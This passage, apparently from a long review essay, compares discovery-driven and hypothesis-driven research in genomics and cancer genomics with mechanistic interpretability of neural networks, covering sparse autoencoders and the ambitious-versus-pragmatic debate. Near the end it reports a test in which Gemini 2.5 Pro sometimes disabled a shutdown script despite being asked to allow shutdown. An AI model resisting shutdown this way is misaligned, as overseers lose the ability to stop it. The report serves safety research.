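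Weinberg had predicted that careers in small laboratories would become unattractive. The best evidence for this appeared in about 2022, when many heads of laboratories said they could no longer find enough postdoctoral researchers, the recently qualified scientists who do much of the work. NIH asked a committee to look into the shortage, and in December 2023 it recommended a minimum salary of $70,000 and a five-year limit on such posts. Young biologists were leaving for industry because universities paid them badly and offered few permanent jobs. But many of the companies that hired them wanted people who could work with large amounts of genomic data.

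## How hypotheses entered the collection and use of genome data

Weinberg and Golub disagreed about whether hypotheses or data should come first, but both wrote as though scientists could collect data without a hypothesis. Some biologists and philosophers doubt that anyone can. If they are right, the genome project was less unusual as science than its supporters and critics thought, and it makes more sense to ask when hypotheses came in.

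### Goodman's editorial and the replies

In *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, an editorial in *Genome Research*, Goodman (1999) defended collecting data without a hypothesis, mainly on grounds of cost. When measurements were expensive, a hypothesis helped researchers choose the few worth making. Goodman thought that once machines had made measurements cheap, a shared pool of data might cost less than overlapping experiments in many laboratories, even if some of the data went unused.

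She also worried about what researchers miss when they are looking for one thing. Her examples of surprising discoveries included Barbara McClintock's finding that some pieces of DNA move around the genome and Thomas Cech's finding that an RNA molecule can cut and rejoin itself. These examples do not suit her purpose well, because both discoveries came from planned experiments. McClintock was breeding maize to study how chromosomes break, and Cech was looking for the enzyme that cut the RNA. Their discoveries are a reason to pay attention to unexpected results, but not to work without a plan.

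Two replies appeared the following March. A scientist at the Montreal Genome Centre wrote in *Unlimited Hypothesis Research* (2000) that nobody had begun the genome project without thinking about what the data were for, and that measurements would never be free. The scientist also warned Goodman that a laboratory that doesn't know what it wants to learn may leave out necessary controls or use up a biopsy it can't replace. Goodman agreed, but answered that the same can happen to a laboratory whose hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

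The Cancer Genome Atlas later had a similar problem. As Plutynski explains in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, its early biopsies were preserved in formalin and wax. RNA partly breaks down in such samples, so they are unreliable for measuring gene activity. Researchers later found that frozen tissue worked better.

Łastowski and Makałowski (2000), in *Methodological Function of Hypotheses in Science*, objected on more philosophical grounds that facts alone don't show which of them matter. In their account, researchers start with simplified descriptions that leave out whatever they consider inessential, and use these descriptions to select data. They should then keep the description that survives attempts to prove it false and explains the most.

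Goodman accepted that hypotheses need tests like these. She said she was criticizing laboratories and funding agencies that insist on a hypothesis before any data are collected. Neither reply really defended that requirement.

### A gorilla in the data

Goodman had no direct evidence that a hypothesis makes researchers miss things. Yanai and Lercher (2020) tried to provide some in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They asked students to analyse made-up data on 1,786 people, which gave each person's body mass index and number of steps on one day.

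One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and that men who took more steps had a higher one. They also had to report anything else they could conclude. The other students only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

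Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses (64 percent) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26 percent). The first group was thus about two and a half times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher describe that group as almost five times as likely, but their figure is a ratio of odds. With only 33 students, the true difference could be much smaller.

The students who missed the gorilla also tested their hypotheses badly. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* points out that no correlation analysis is valid for data shaped like a gorilla. Two of the three hypotheses were about correlations, so a careful student would have plotted the data before testing them. Yanai and Lercher could reply that the narrow task made the students careless.

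Both groups received data that someone else had assembled, so the experiment is evidence about how to analyse data, whereas biologists in 1990 had been arguing about whether to collect them. One of Yanai and Lercher's examples from their own research has the same limitation, because they had a hypothesis when they collected the data and dropped it during the analysis. They measured gene activity in the embryos of five worm species, hoping to learn how the genes control one another. Instead they noticed a distinctive stage of development, apparently the one at which embryos of related species are most alike.

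Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher want to keep hypotheses. They call exploration "night science" and admit that it produces many false leads, which "day science" then has to test.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because even an open-ended search requires tools, and the choice of tools depends on what researchers expect to find. They count any hunch, or even the choice of a statistical method, as a "proto-hypothesis".

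They also denied that missing the gorilla was a failure, arguing that a meteorologist has no reason to care if a cloud looks like a gorilla. In an earlier experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues presumed that the radiologists would have found it if told to look for an animal.

In the search for gravitational waves, theory came first. Physicists predicted the waves, built detectors sensitive enough to find them, and in 2015 recognised a signal by comparing it with waves they had calculated in advance. The Human Genome Project did not work this way, because nobody had a theory that predicted what most of the sequence would contain.

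Felin and colleagues admit that they may seem to be stretching the word "hypothesis". If choosing to read DNA counts as having a hypothesis, then everyone in the genome debate was doing hypothesis-driven research, and we would need another name for the kind Weinberg wanted to protect. A more useful question is whether any result could have counted against an assumption. The genome project's planners assumed that the order of the bases was worth knowing, but no particular order could have proved them wrong.

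The two sides also disagreed about an electrical current in the heart's natural pacemaker. Physiologists recorded it in 1979, and it behaved almost exactly as an earlier model predicted. But it did not reverse direction when they made the inside of the cell more negative, so they called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher used it as an example of data producing a surprise. In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) answered that many currents behave this way and that this one was surprising only because of the model, which one of them, Denis Noble, had helped to develop. Both descriptions seem right, because nobody would have noticed anything odd without the model, even though it had not been used to predict the oddity.

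### What the cancer atlas took for granted

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a harder case than the genome project because its planners made assumptions that could turn out to be wrong. According to Plutynski, they assumed that the causes of cancer act mainly through mutations and damaged chromosomes, and that researchers can tell driver mutations from passengers. They expected the drivers to play a distinctive part in starting and advancing the disease, and to lead to better drugs and more accurate prognoses. They also expected the genes that laboratories had already linked to cancer to turn up in the tumours.

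These assumptions affected which data the researchers collected. In a trial run for the atlas, three sequencing centres studied 188 lung tumours but read only 623 genes, chosen as likely cancer genes. Researchers also took the atlas's samples when doctors first diagnosed the disease, because the planners expected the mutations that start a cancer to remain in it. Researchers realised only later that tumours can acquire further important mutations as they grow, and many now want samples from several stages.

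Sequencing soon challenged at least one assumption about cancer. Biologists had expected a cancer to have about five to eight important mutations, and leukaemias perhaps fewer. When Timothy Ley's group sequenced its second leukaemia genome, it found more than 500 mutations present in every cell of the cancer.

Ley considered three explanations. All the mutations might have occurred at once in a single cell. The cancer might have needed 500 separate events, which nobody found plausible. Or most of the mutations might have built up harmlessly in a blood stem cell over the patient's life, before one that mattered made the cell multiply and its descendants inherited the rest.

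Ley kept the assumption that only a few mutations matter and looked for a way to explain the others. The third explanation could be tested, which made it more than a defence of a favourite theory. If it was right, healthy people's blood stem cells should also contain many mutations, and older people's should contain more. In 2012 John Welch, Daniel Link, Ley and their colleagues reported finding both patterns. Ley's group had started with a broad assumption, and a surprise in the data led them to test a narrow hypothesis.

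The atlas was less able to test whether driver mutations are enough to cause cancer, because it used healthy tissue only as a standard for comparison. In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and his colleagues at the Sanger Institute looked for such mutations in normal eyelid skin from four people and found at least one in roughly a quarter of the cells. Driver mutations evidently cause cancer only in combination with other conditions. Plutynski writes that while the atlas was running, researchers came to appreciate how much the immune system and surrounding tissue affect a tumour's growth.

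So Felin and colleagues are right about the atlas, where expectations determined which genes, tissues and moments researchers examined. But the planners had not said which genes were drivers, so *IDH1* could still be a surprise.

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that technical advances have often driven science by making new observations possible, and they treat sequencing as a case where this led to new questions. Stevens makes a similar claim in *Dr. Sanger, meet Mr. Moore* about the cheaper sequencing machines available since 2005. The leukaemia result fits this view, because nobody could ask why a cancer had 500 mutations until someone could count them. But a technology can raise far more questions than scientists have time for, so they still have to choose among them.

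### Which genes laboratories study

The finished sequence gave every laboratory the same list of genes. In a 1991 essay, which Ratti and Stoeger quote, Walter Gilbert predicted that biologists would no longer have to begin by isolating a gene, but would look it up and start from a theoretical guess about what it did. He expected the work to remain "small science".

Many laboratories kept studying the genes they already knew. In 2011 Aled Edwards and his colleagues estimated that more than three-quarters of research on human proteins still concerned the 10 percent that biologists knew before the genome was mapped.

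In 2018 Stoeger, Luís Amaral and two colleagues used a computer program to predict how much attention each gene receives. They gave it information about the genes' physical, chemical and biological properties, such as their length and how much RNA cells make from them, and about earlier research on related genes in model organisms. The program predicted fairly accurately how many papers there were on a gene, when the first one appeared and how much NIH money had gone into studying it. Many of the properties had made genes easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

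The group also found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to go on to run a laboratory. This gives young scientists a good reason to be cautious about choosing such genes, though it doesn't prove that the choice harmed the researchers' careers.

Biologists have studied some genes more than others partly because they found the important ones first, especially in cancer. But that can't be the whole explanation. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which disables mouse genes and examines the animals, has found many genes that affect the body but that no small laboratory has studied in detail.

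Ratti and Stoeger asked whether large projects had changed what small laboratories study. They call a project a "facilitator" if it helps laboratories study their own questions, and "epistemically centralizing" if laboratories take their questions from it. Many critics in 1990 had feared that the Human Genome Project would be centralizing in this sense.

Ratti and Stoeger view the genome project as a facilitator. One of their examples is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. It requires two short pieces of DNA, called primers, that match the ends of the stretch. Whatever gene they study, researchers can use the whole genome sequence to check by computer whether the primers also match somewhere else, instead of finding out by trial and error. Ratti and Stoeger don't measure how much time such shortcuts save, but almost every molecular biology laboratory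 uses them.

They expected the cancer atlas to have had more influence on the choice of questions, because it provided evidence about which genes were worth investigating. To test this, they counted the papers on each of a list of known cancer genes in PubMed, a biomedical research database, and compared the years up to 2008, when the atlas published its first study, with 2009 to 2015. The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the order of the genes by number of papers had not changed. *IDH1* and *IDH2* were the notable exceptions, but the atlas was only one of several groups that had drawn attention to them.

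They also worked out each gene's share of all papers on human genes, dividing any paper on several genes equally among them. They compared this with the share it would have if biologists studied every gene equally:

score = log₂(actual share ÷ equal share).

With 20,000 genes, an equal share is 0.005 percent. A gene with 0.02 percent of the papers has four times that share, so its score is 2. In the latest period, 60 percent of the cancer genes scored above zero, but most had already passed their peak:

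| Period in which a gene's share was highest | Share of cancer genes |
|---|---|
| 1980s | 17% |
| 1990s | 45% |
| 2000s | 19% |
| 2010 to 2014 | 19% |

Some of the early peaks are probably an effect of the method, as Ratti and Stoeger recognise. When biologists knew of fewer genes, each one had a larger share of the papers.

Their last test concerned 223 genes in which the atlas's 2008 study had confirmed mutations. Half of these genes already had more papers about them than 92 percent of all human genes, and this did not change after 2008. The test is weaker than it looks because the atlas had sequenced only about 600 genes in that study, many of them already suspected of a role in cancer. The 223 were therefore likely to be well known and had little room to rise relative to other genes. The study also found only eight of them to be mutated significantly more often than chance would explain.

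Ratti and Stoeger conclude that the atlas mostly did not determine what small laboratories studied. They suggest this may be because laboratories had already found most of the cancer genes. Their counts stop in 2015, a year before the atlas ended, so the counts could have missed a later effect.

A 2024 study by Reese Richardson, Stoeger and their colleagues helps explain why so many genes remain neglected. For experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, they compared the genes that stood out in the results with those named in the papers' titles and abstracts. Little-studied genes often appeared in the results, but researchers tended to name better-known ones instead. Researchers who cited these experiments in later papers did not take up the neglected genes either.

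A laboratory can measure every gene without a hypothesis and still write mainly about genes it already knew. This is often sensible, because researchers already have antibodies, mutant mice and earlier papers for familiar genes, which help them interpret the results. But focusing on these genes loses much of the advantage of measuring every gene.

The concentration on familiar genes fits the view that the genome project was a facilitator, because the project let laboratories choose which genes to study. NIH's later Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme offered funding for research on neglected genes from families that drugs can often affect. Ratti and Stoeger see this as a deliberate attempt to influence what small laboratories study, which the genome project was not.

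### When researchers fix a hypothesis and how narrow it is

Discovery science and hypothesis-driven research both begin with assumptions. They differ in how narrow those assumptions are and in when researchers choose a specific hypothesis to test.

| Research | Assumption before collecting data | When researchers fixed a specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hobbs's study of *PCSK9* | Broken copies of this gene lower cholesterol | Before collecting data |
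| The atlas's first brain cancer study | Drivers are probably among about 600 genes | After seeing which genes were mutated |
| The 2007 study of fetal haemoglobin | Common variants somewhere in the genome affect it | After finding the region around *BCL11A* |
| The Human Genome Project | The order of the bases is worth knowing | Often years later, in other laboratories |

The difference has practical consequences. Suppose a geneticist compares patients with healthy people and accepts a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If she tests one gene, that is a reasonable standard. If she tests 20,000, about 1,000 will pass by chance. To keep the risk of even one false result at about 5 percent, she has to use a threshold of

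0.05 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0000025

for each gene. She then needs more patients to detect the same effect. The two thresholds correspond to results 1.96 and 4.71 standard errors from zero, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect adds 0.84 to each. The number of patients therefore rises by a factor of

((4.71 + 0.84) ÷ (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 3.9.

So she needs about four times as many patients to search every gene as to test one. The broad search is worthwhile if nobody has a good candidate gene, but otherwise about three-quarters of its patients are unnecessary.

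The timing of a hypothesis matters because the data that suggested it can't also test it independently. When researchers test 20,000 genes, the strongest result is probably partly due to luck, so they need to check it in other people or by experiment. A geneticist who named the gene before looking at the data has less need to allow for luck.

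## What a complete description of a neural network would contain

Some AI researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, also have to choose between describing a whole system first and starting from a particular question. A network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next. Nobody chooses these numbers directly. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after every attempt at a task, which for a language model is predicting the next word of a text. The developers end up with a working program but don't know how it works.

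Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out how neural networks work internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Roelof Botha compared interpretability research to the Human Genome Project. He said biologists first had to read DNA and are now starting to edit it. His guest, Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, agreed and said his company thinks about the analogy a lot. Ho called what researchers have so far "a partial mapping" and predicted that they would "figure it all out" in 2028, though Goodfire sells interpretability and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

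### A sequence that costs nothing to read

The genome project took years to read human DNA. If a neural network's weights are its equivalent of a DNA sequence, its developers have the exact value of every weight as soon as training ends. Outsiders can download the weights of open models, but not those of private models.

Researchers with access can also record the activity of every part of the network as it processes a text, change any number and run the same text again. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but points out that the numbers alone are not an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the researchers to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body. They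 lack the annotation, an account of what the parts are and what they do.

Annotating a genome is easier than annotating a neural network in two ways. First, a cell's machinery starts and stops copying DNA at particular places, so biologists can collect the RNA and see which stretch of DNA it came from. Nobody has found comparable boundaries in a network's weights. Second, people's genomes are so similar that one reference has served for decades, while each network has its own weights. Ho said similar circuits tend to emerge in different networks. If that holds widely, researchers could reuse some of their annotation, but they would have to check it against each new model.

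### Features, superposition and circuits

A network's neurons, each of which produces a single number, are the obvious parts to describe. Researchers started with them but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A widely held explanation is superposition. At each layer of a language model, the activity for a word is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for a recognisable property of the text. The headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" might involve features for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory.

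If features had to be at right angles to each other, there could be no more features than dimensions. A flat sheet of paper would allow two. But three arrows 120 degrees apart can represent three features on the same sheet, as long as only one is active at a time. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this on a huge scale, which works only if each input involves a small share of the features.

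A circuit is a set of features that the weights connect into a computation. In Ho's example from image recognition, features for a car's windows, body and wheels combine into a feature for a car.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activity x at one layer for each word. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list f, with one number for each entry in a dictionary of directions:

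f = σ(Wx + c).

Here W and c are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Most of f should therefore be zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity as a sum of dictionary directions:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ is how active it is, and b is a fixed offset. Training changes the directions and the other numbers to reduce

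loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary, for instance the sum of all the fᵢ, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activities. Afterwards, researchers label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it, usually with the help of another language model.

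Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for how blue a shape is and one for how square it is. The dictionary's three entries are "blue" (1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "blue square" (0.6, 0.8). The activity to rebuild is (3, 4.2), the offset is zero and λ is 0.1.

| Entries used | Rebuilt activity | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × "blue" + 4.2 × "square" | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
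| 5 × "blue square" | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Training favours the combined entry, even though that entry is less accurate and the network stored the two properties separately. The penalty was meant to make the description easy to read, but it can also hide how the network is organised.

### Three meanings of "complete"

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of variance explained:

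variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activity. A dictionary explains 90 percent if its average squared error is a tenth of the activity's normal variation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got between 83 and 90 percent with dictionaries of 16,384 entries for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 84 to 96 percent for another small model, Pythia-160M, depending on the type of dictionary.

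This is the kind of number Ho had in mind when he said that researchers can already explain "some percentage of the network" and can work on raising it. But a dictionary that explains 90 percent of the variance doesn't necessarily contain 90 percent of the concepts. If a concept comes up in one word in a million and accounts for all of the variance there, leaving it out of the dictionary loses only about a millionth of the total. A safety researcher may be looking for a concept that rare.

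Another way to judge a dictionary is to put its reconstruction back into the network in place of the original activity and see how well the network still predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that of wiping out the layer's activity altogether. Suppose the network's prediction error is 2 normally, 10 with the activity wiped out and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The dictionary has recovered

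(10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2) = 95 percent

of the loss. That sounds almost complete, but a rise from 2 to 2.4 can be the difference between a large model and a much smaller one.

In the best-known result for a large model, OpenAI researchers made a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 in 2024. Sharkey and colleagues report that when the reconstruction was inserted into GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Another group found that reconstructions reduced GPT-2's performance by 40 percent when the dictionary came from general text and by 10 percent when it came from text for one task.

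A complete dictionary would also contain every concept the network uses, but researchers need a list of those concepts to check this. Board games provide one. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies a network trained on the game Othello, where the contents of every square are known at every move. One of its measures, coverage, is whether each known property of the board has a single dictionary entry that tracks it. For another measure, the researchers label an entry with any property it predicts at least 95 percent of the time, then try to rebuild the whole board from the labels of the active entries.

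Nobody has such a list for language. Researchers often can't find a clean entry for a particular concept in a language model's dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues describe a search for the concept of refusing a harmful request, which had a good entry in dictionaries made from chat conversations but not in those made from general text. So what a dictionary contains depends partly on the texts that researchers choose, much as a cDNA library depends on the tissue. It also depends on how the concepts are distributed in those texts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. Geneticists have the same problem with two variants that people always inherit together.

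A full list of features wouldn't explain how the network computes one from another. To study this, researchers often use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a processing step in the network from its input. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 entries each to trace circuits in the Qwen-3 family of language models.

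Such a circuit may give the right answers through different steps from the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that matches the network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. Testing the steps by switching off parts is difficult because, according to Quanta Magazine, some networks contain many separate groups of parts that do the same thing, and other parts sometimes take over when researchers turn one off. Yeast biologists had a similar problem when most of the genes they deleted seemed not to matter.

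### The size of the effort so far

The largest public collection of these tools is Gemma Scope 2. Google released it in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 language models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 entries, and four chosen layers of each model also have one with a million (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). These dictionaries are all far smaller than the one for GPT-4, which has 16 million entries but did not cover every layer.

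*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, promises "full coverage at scale". The release has tools for every layer of every model in the family, but this does not mean that they find every concept. Making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The Gemma 3 models have about 44 billion parameters in total, or 89 billion counting the basic and chat versions separately, so the tools are more than ten times as large as the models they describe. Much of that size is duplication, because the release includes several alternative dictionaries for the same layer. Still, it is unclear how large a description can grow before it stops being useful. Sharkey and colleagues note that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser would eventually produce one entry for each piece of data, which would explain nothing.

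### Larger dictionaries and split features

Early experiments found that a larger dictionary can split an entry from a smaller one into several. A small dictionary might have one entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) recounts that a larger dictionary had separate entries for the digits in base64, the letters, and the passages that encode ordinary text. If features are natural units, a larger dictionary should instead contain the smaller one's entries and add some that were missing.

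In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries contain a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They made eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction because they held information it had missed, while others made it worse because they repeated what was already there.

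The group then trained a sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's directions instead of a network's activity. Many entries split into simpler ones. The entry for Einstein, for example, split into entries including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The group explained this with an example like the one above. A network that stores three colours and three shapes has six basic features, but a large dictionary may have nine entries, one for each coloured shape, because it can then describe each picture with one entry instead of two.

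Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the best defence of natural units so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the network's activity is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. They prove that, if the features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. They also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will still find the most common features if it uses the right number of entries at a time.

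If they are right, the common features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. The group tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They made dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and counted two entries as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. About 70 percent of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones.

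The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it and its narrower versions. This happened with a feature for words beginning with "a". Dictionaries of intermediate size had entries for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" and did worse at recognising "a" in general, but the largest ones recovered it. When the group let the smaller dictionaries use as many entries at a time as the largest, the dip disappeared. So some of the splitting that worried earlier researchers may come from making the dictionary too sparse. In the blue-square example, there is no reason to combine the entries if there is no penalty for using two.

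These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated them on the inner layers of a chat model. The proof also depends on an assumption that is false for at least some networks. For instance, GPT-2 seems to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can describe.

### Different features from the same data

Researchers can also make several dictionaries of the same size from the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts with. Ideally, these dictionaries would agree, as two maps of the same genome should.

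Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement than that. They compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and only 30 percent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other. For Pythia-160M and dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, the figure was 42 percent. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the entries appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains one dictionary misses features that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not an exhaustive list of the features it uses.

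Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, an entry reappeared in about three-quarters of the other dictionaries. Their test was more lenient, because it compared only the directions used to rebuild the activity, while Paulo and Belrose also required the directions used to detect a feature to match. The group compared several types of sparse autoencoder:

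| Type | Average entries active | Variance explained | Entries found in at least 95% of repeats | Entries found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number active | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number active | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number active | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Separate threshold for each entry | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

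The most reproducible dictionary explains the least variance, so a researcher who tries only to raise the variance explained may get a less reliable list of features. The trade-off isn't absolute, as the last row shows. The group later built a dictionary from the entries that recurred most often across runs, with almost no loss of variance explained.

The share of unstable entries levelled off at about 8 percent after training on 10 billion words and word fragments. But removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, and many were for trivial things such as punctuation or fragments of words.

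The unstable entries weren't simply noise either, because although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they filled much the same region of the space. Two surveyors can likewise map the same field with grids laid at different angles. The group reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. Dictionaries found the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In such a region, there may be no correct list of individual features.

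A convincing label is poor evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. An automatic labelling program still gave some of the entries descriptions that scored well, but few of those entries reappeared when the group repeated the dictionary training.

### Why genes were easier to count

The number of human protein-coding genes settled at about 20,000 because independent methods approached the same answer. In the comparison by Maquedano and colleagues, 88 percent of the genes in any of the three main catalogues were in all three. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 30 percent overlap for Llama, because the gene catalogues borrow from one another and the two dictionaries were trained separately. But biologists can also check a disputed gene by looking for its protein, and no equally direct test exists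 for a disputed feature.

The number of entries in a dictionary can't be used as a count of a network's features. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, researchers choose that number before training, and nobody knows how many features the network has. Researchers chose to build a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, and about 7 percent of those entries were never active.

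Features seem more like non-coding RNA genes, whose number depends on how hard laboratories search and what they agree to count. The result from Peng and colleagues suggests that a dictionary will include the common features, as a cDNA library includes the very active genes, but the result applies only to features that are frequent compared with everything the dictionary leaves out. Biologists could eventually look up the rarer genes in the genome. Interpretability researchers have had the equivalent, a network's weights, from the start, but they don't yet know how to read features from them. Most of their methods analyse the network's activity and make little use of its weights. Ho said that Lee Sharkey, who helped to introduce sparse autoencoders for language models, was now working at Goodfire on methods that start from the weights.

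## Whether to characterise neural networks exhaustively or question by question

Interpretability researchers can try to describe everything in a neural network, or they can start with a question and describe only the parts that bear on it. In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave nearly opposite advice about this choice. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued for full understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why the team had stopped pursuing that goal.

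The dispute resembles the one between Weinberg and Golub, except that here the doubters had helped build the catalogue. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 within weeks of the team's announcement.

### Full understanding or useful tasks

The OpenAI essayist gives two main reasons for wanting to understand neural networks fully. First, full understanding makes faults easier to find. A programmer who can watch the whole program run may notice many wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing out a few values at a time reveals little with each attempt. Second, future AI will probably look very different from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to show warning signs before it fails, if developers know why it works.

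Nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but the essayist thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a feature's activity with the values its written explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs as well. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions.

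The essay's best evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But OpenAI found these in models it had trained from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison is weaker evidence of progress on existing models, as the essayist acknowledges.

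Nanda's team starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a task on today's models that would measure progress on it. The team tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may explore without a task in mind, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

One of its examples involves no interpretability tools. In a test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that its instructions conflicted, since it couldn't both finish its task and shut down. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

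The team does not claim that full understanding is impossible, and it wants some people to keep pursuing it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of that goal is "probably dead". Sharkey and his many co-authors, including Nanda, do not choose a side in their 2025 survey. They treat interpretability as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals, but list better ways of taking networks apart among the unsolved problems.

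Each side has a good objection to the other. One reader of the OpenAI essay replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader asked what makes the programme ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable. Another reader objected to the pragmatic approach on the grounds that if developers find a warning signal inside a model and train the model until the signal disappears, the training may only hide the problem, while someone who understood the cause could fix it.

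*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects that comparing interpretability with methods that need few resources favours the methods that win the comparison over those that produce understanding. This worry is fair when the tasks are badly chosen, but understanding should also let people do or predict something they otherwise couldn't.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Nanda's team, tested in 2025 whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary helps to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They used Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The rival method was a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to find one direction w in the network's activity x and gives each request the score

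score = w · x + b,

where b is a constant. A probe needs no dictionary, but someone has to decide what it should detect and supply the examples.

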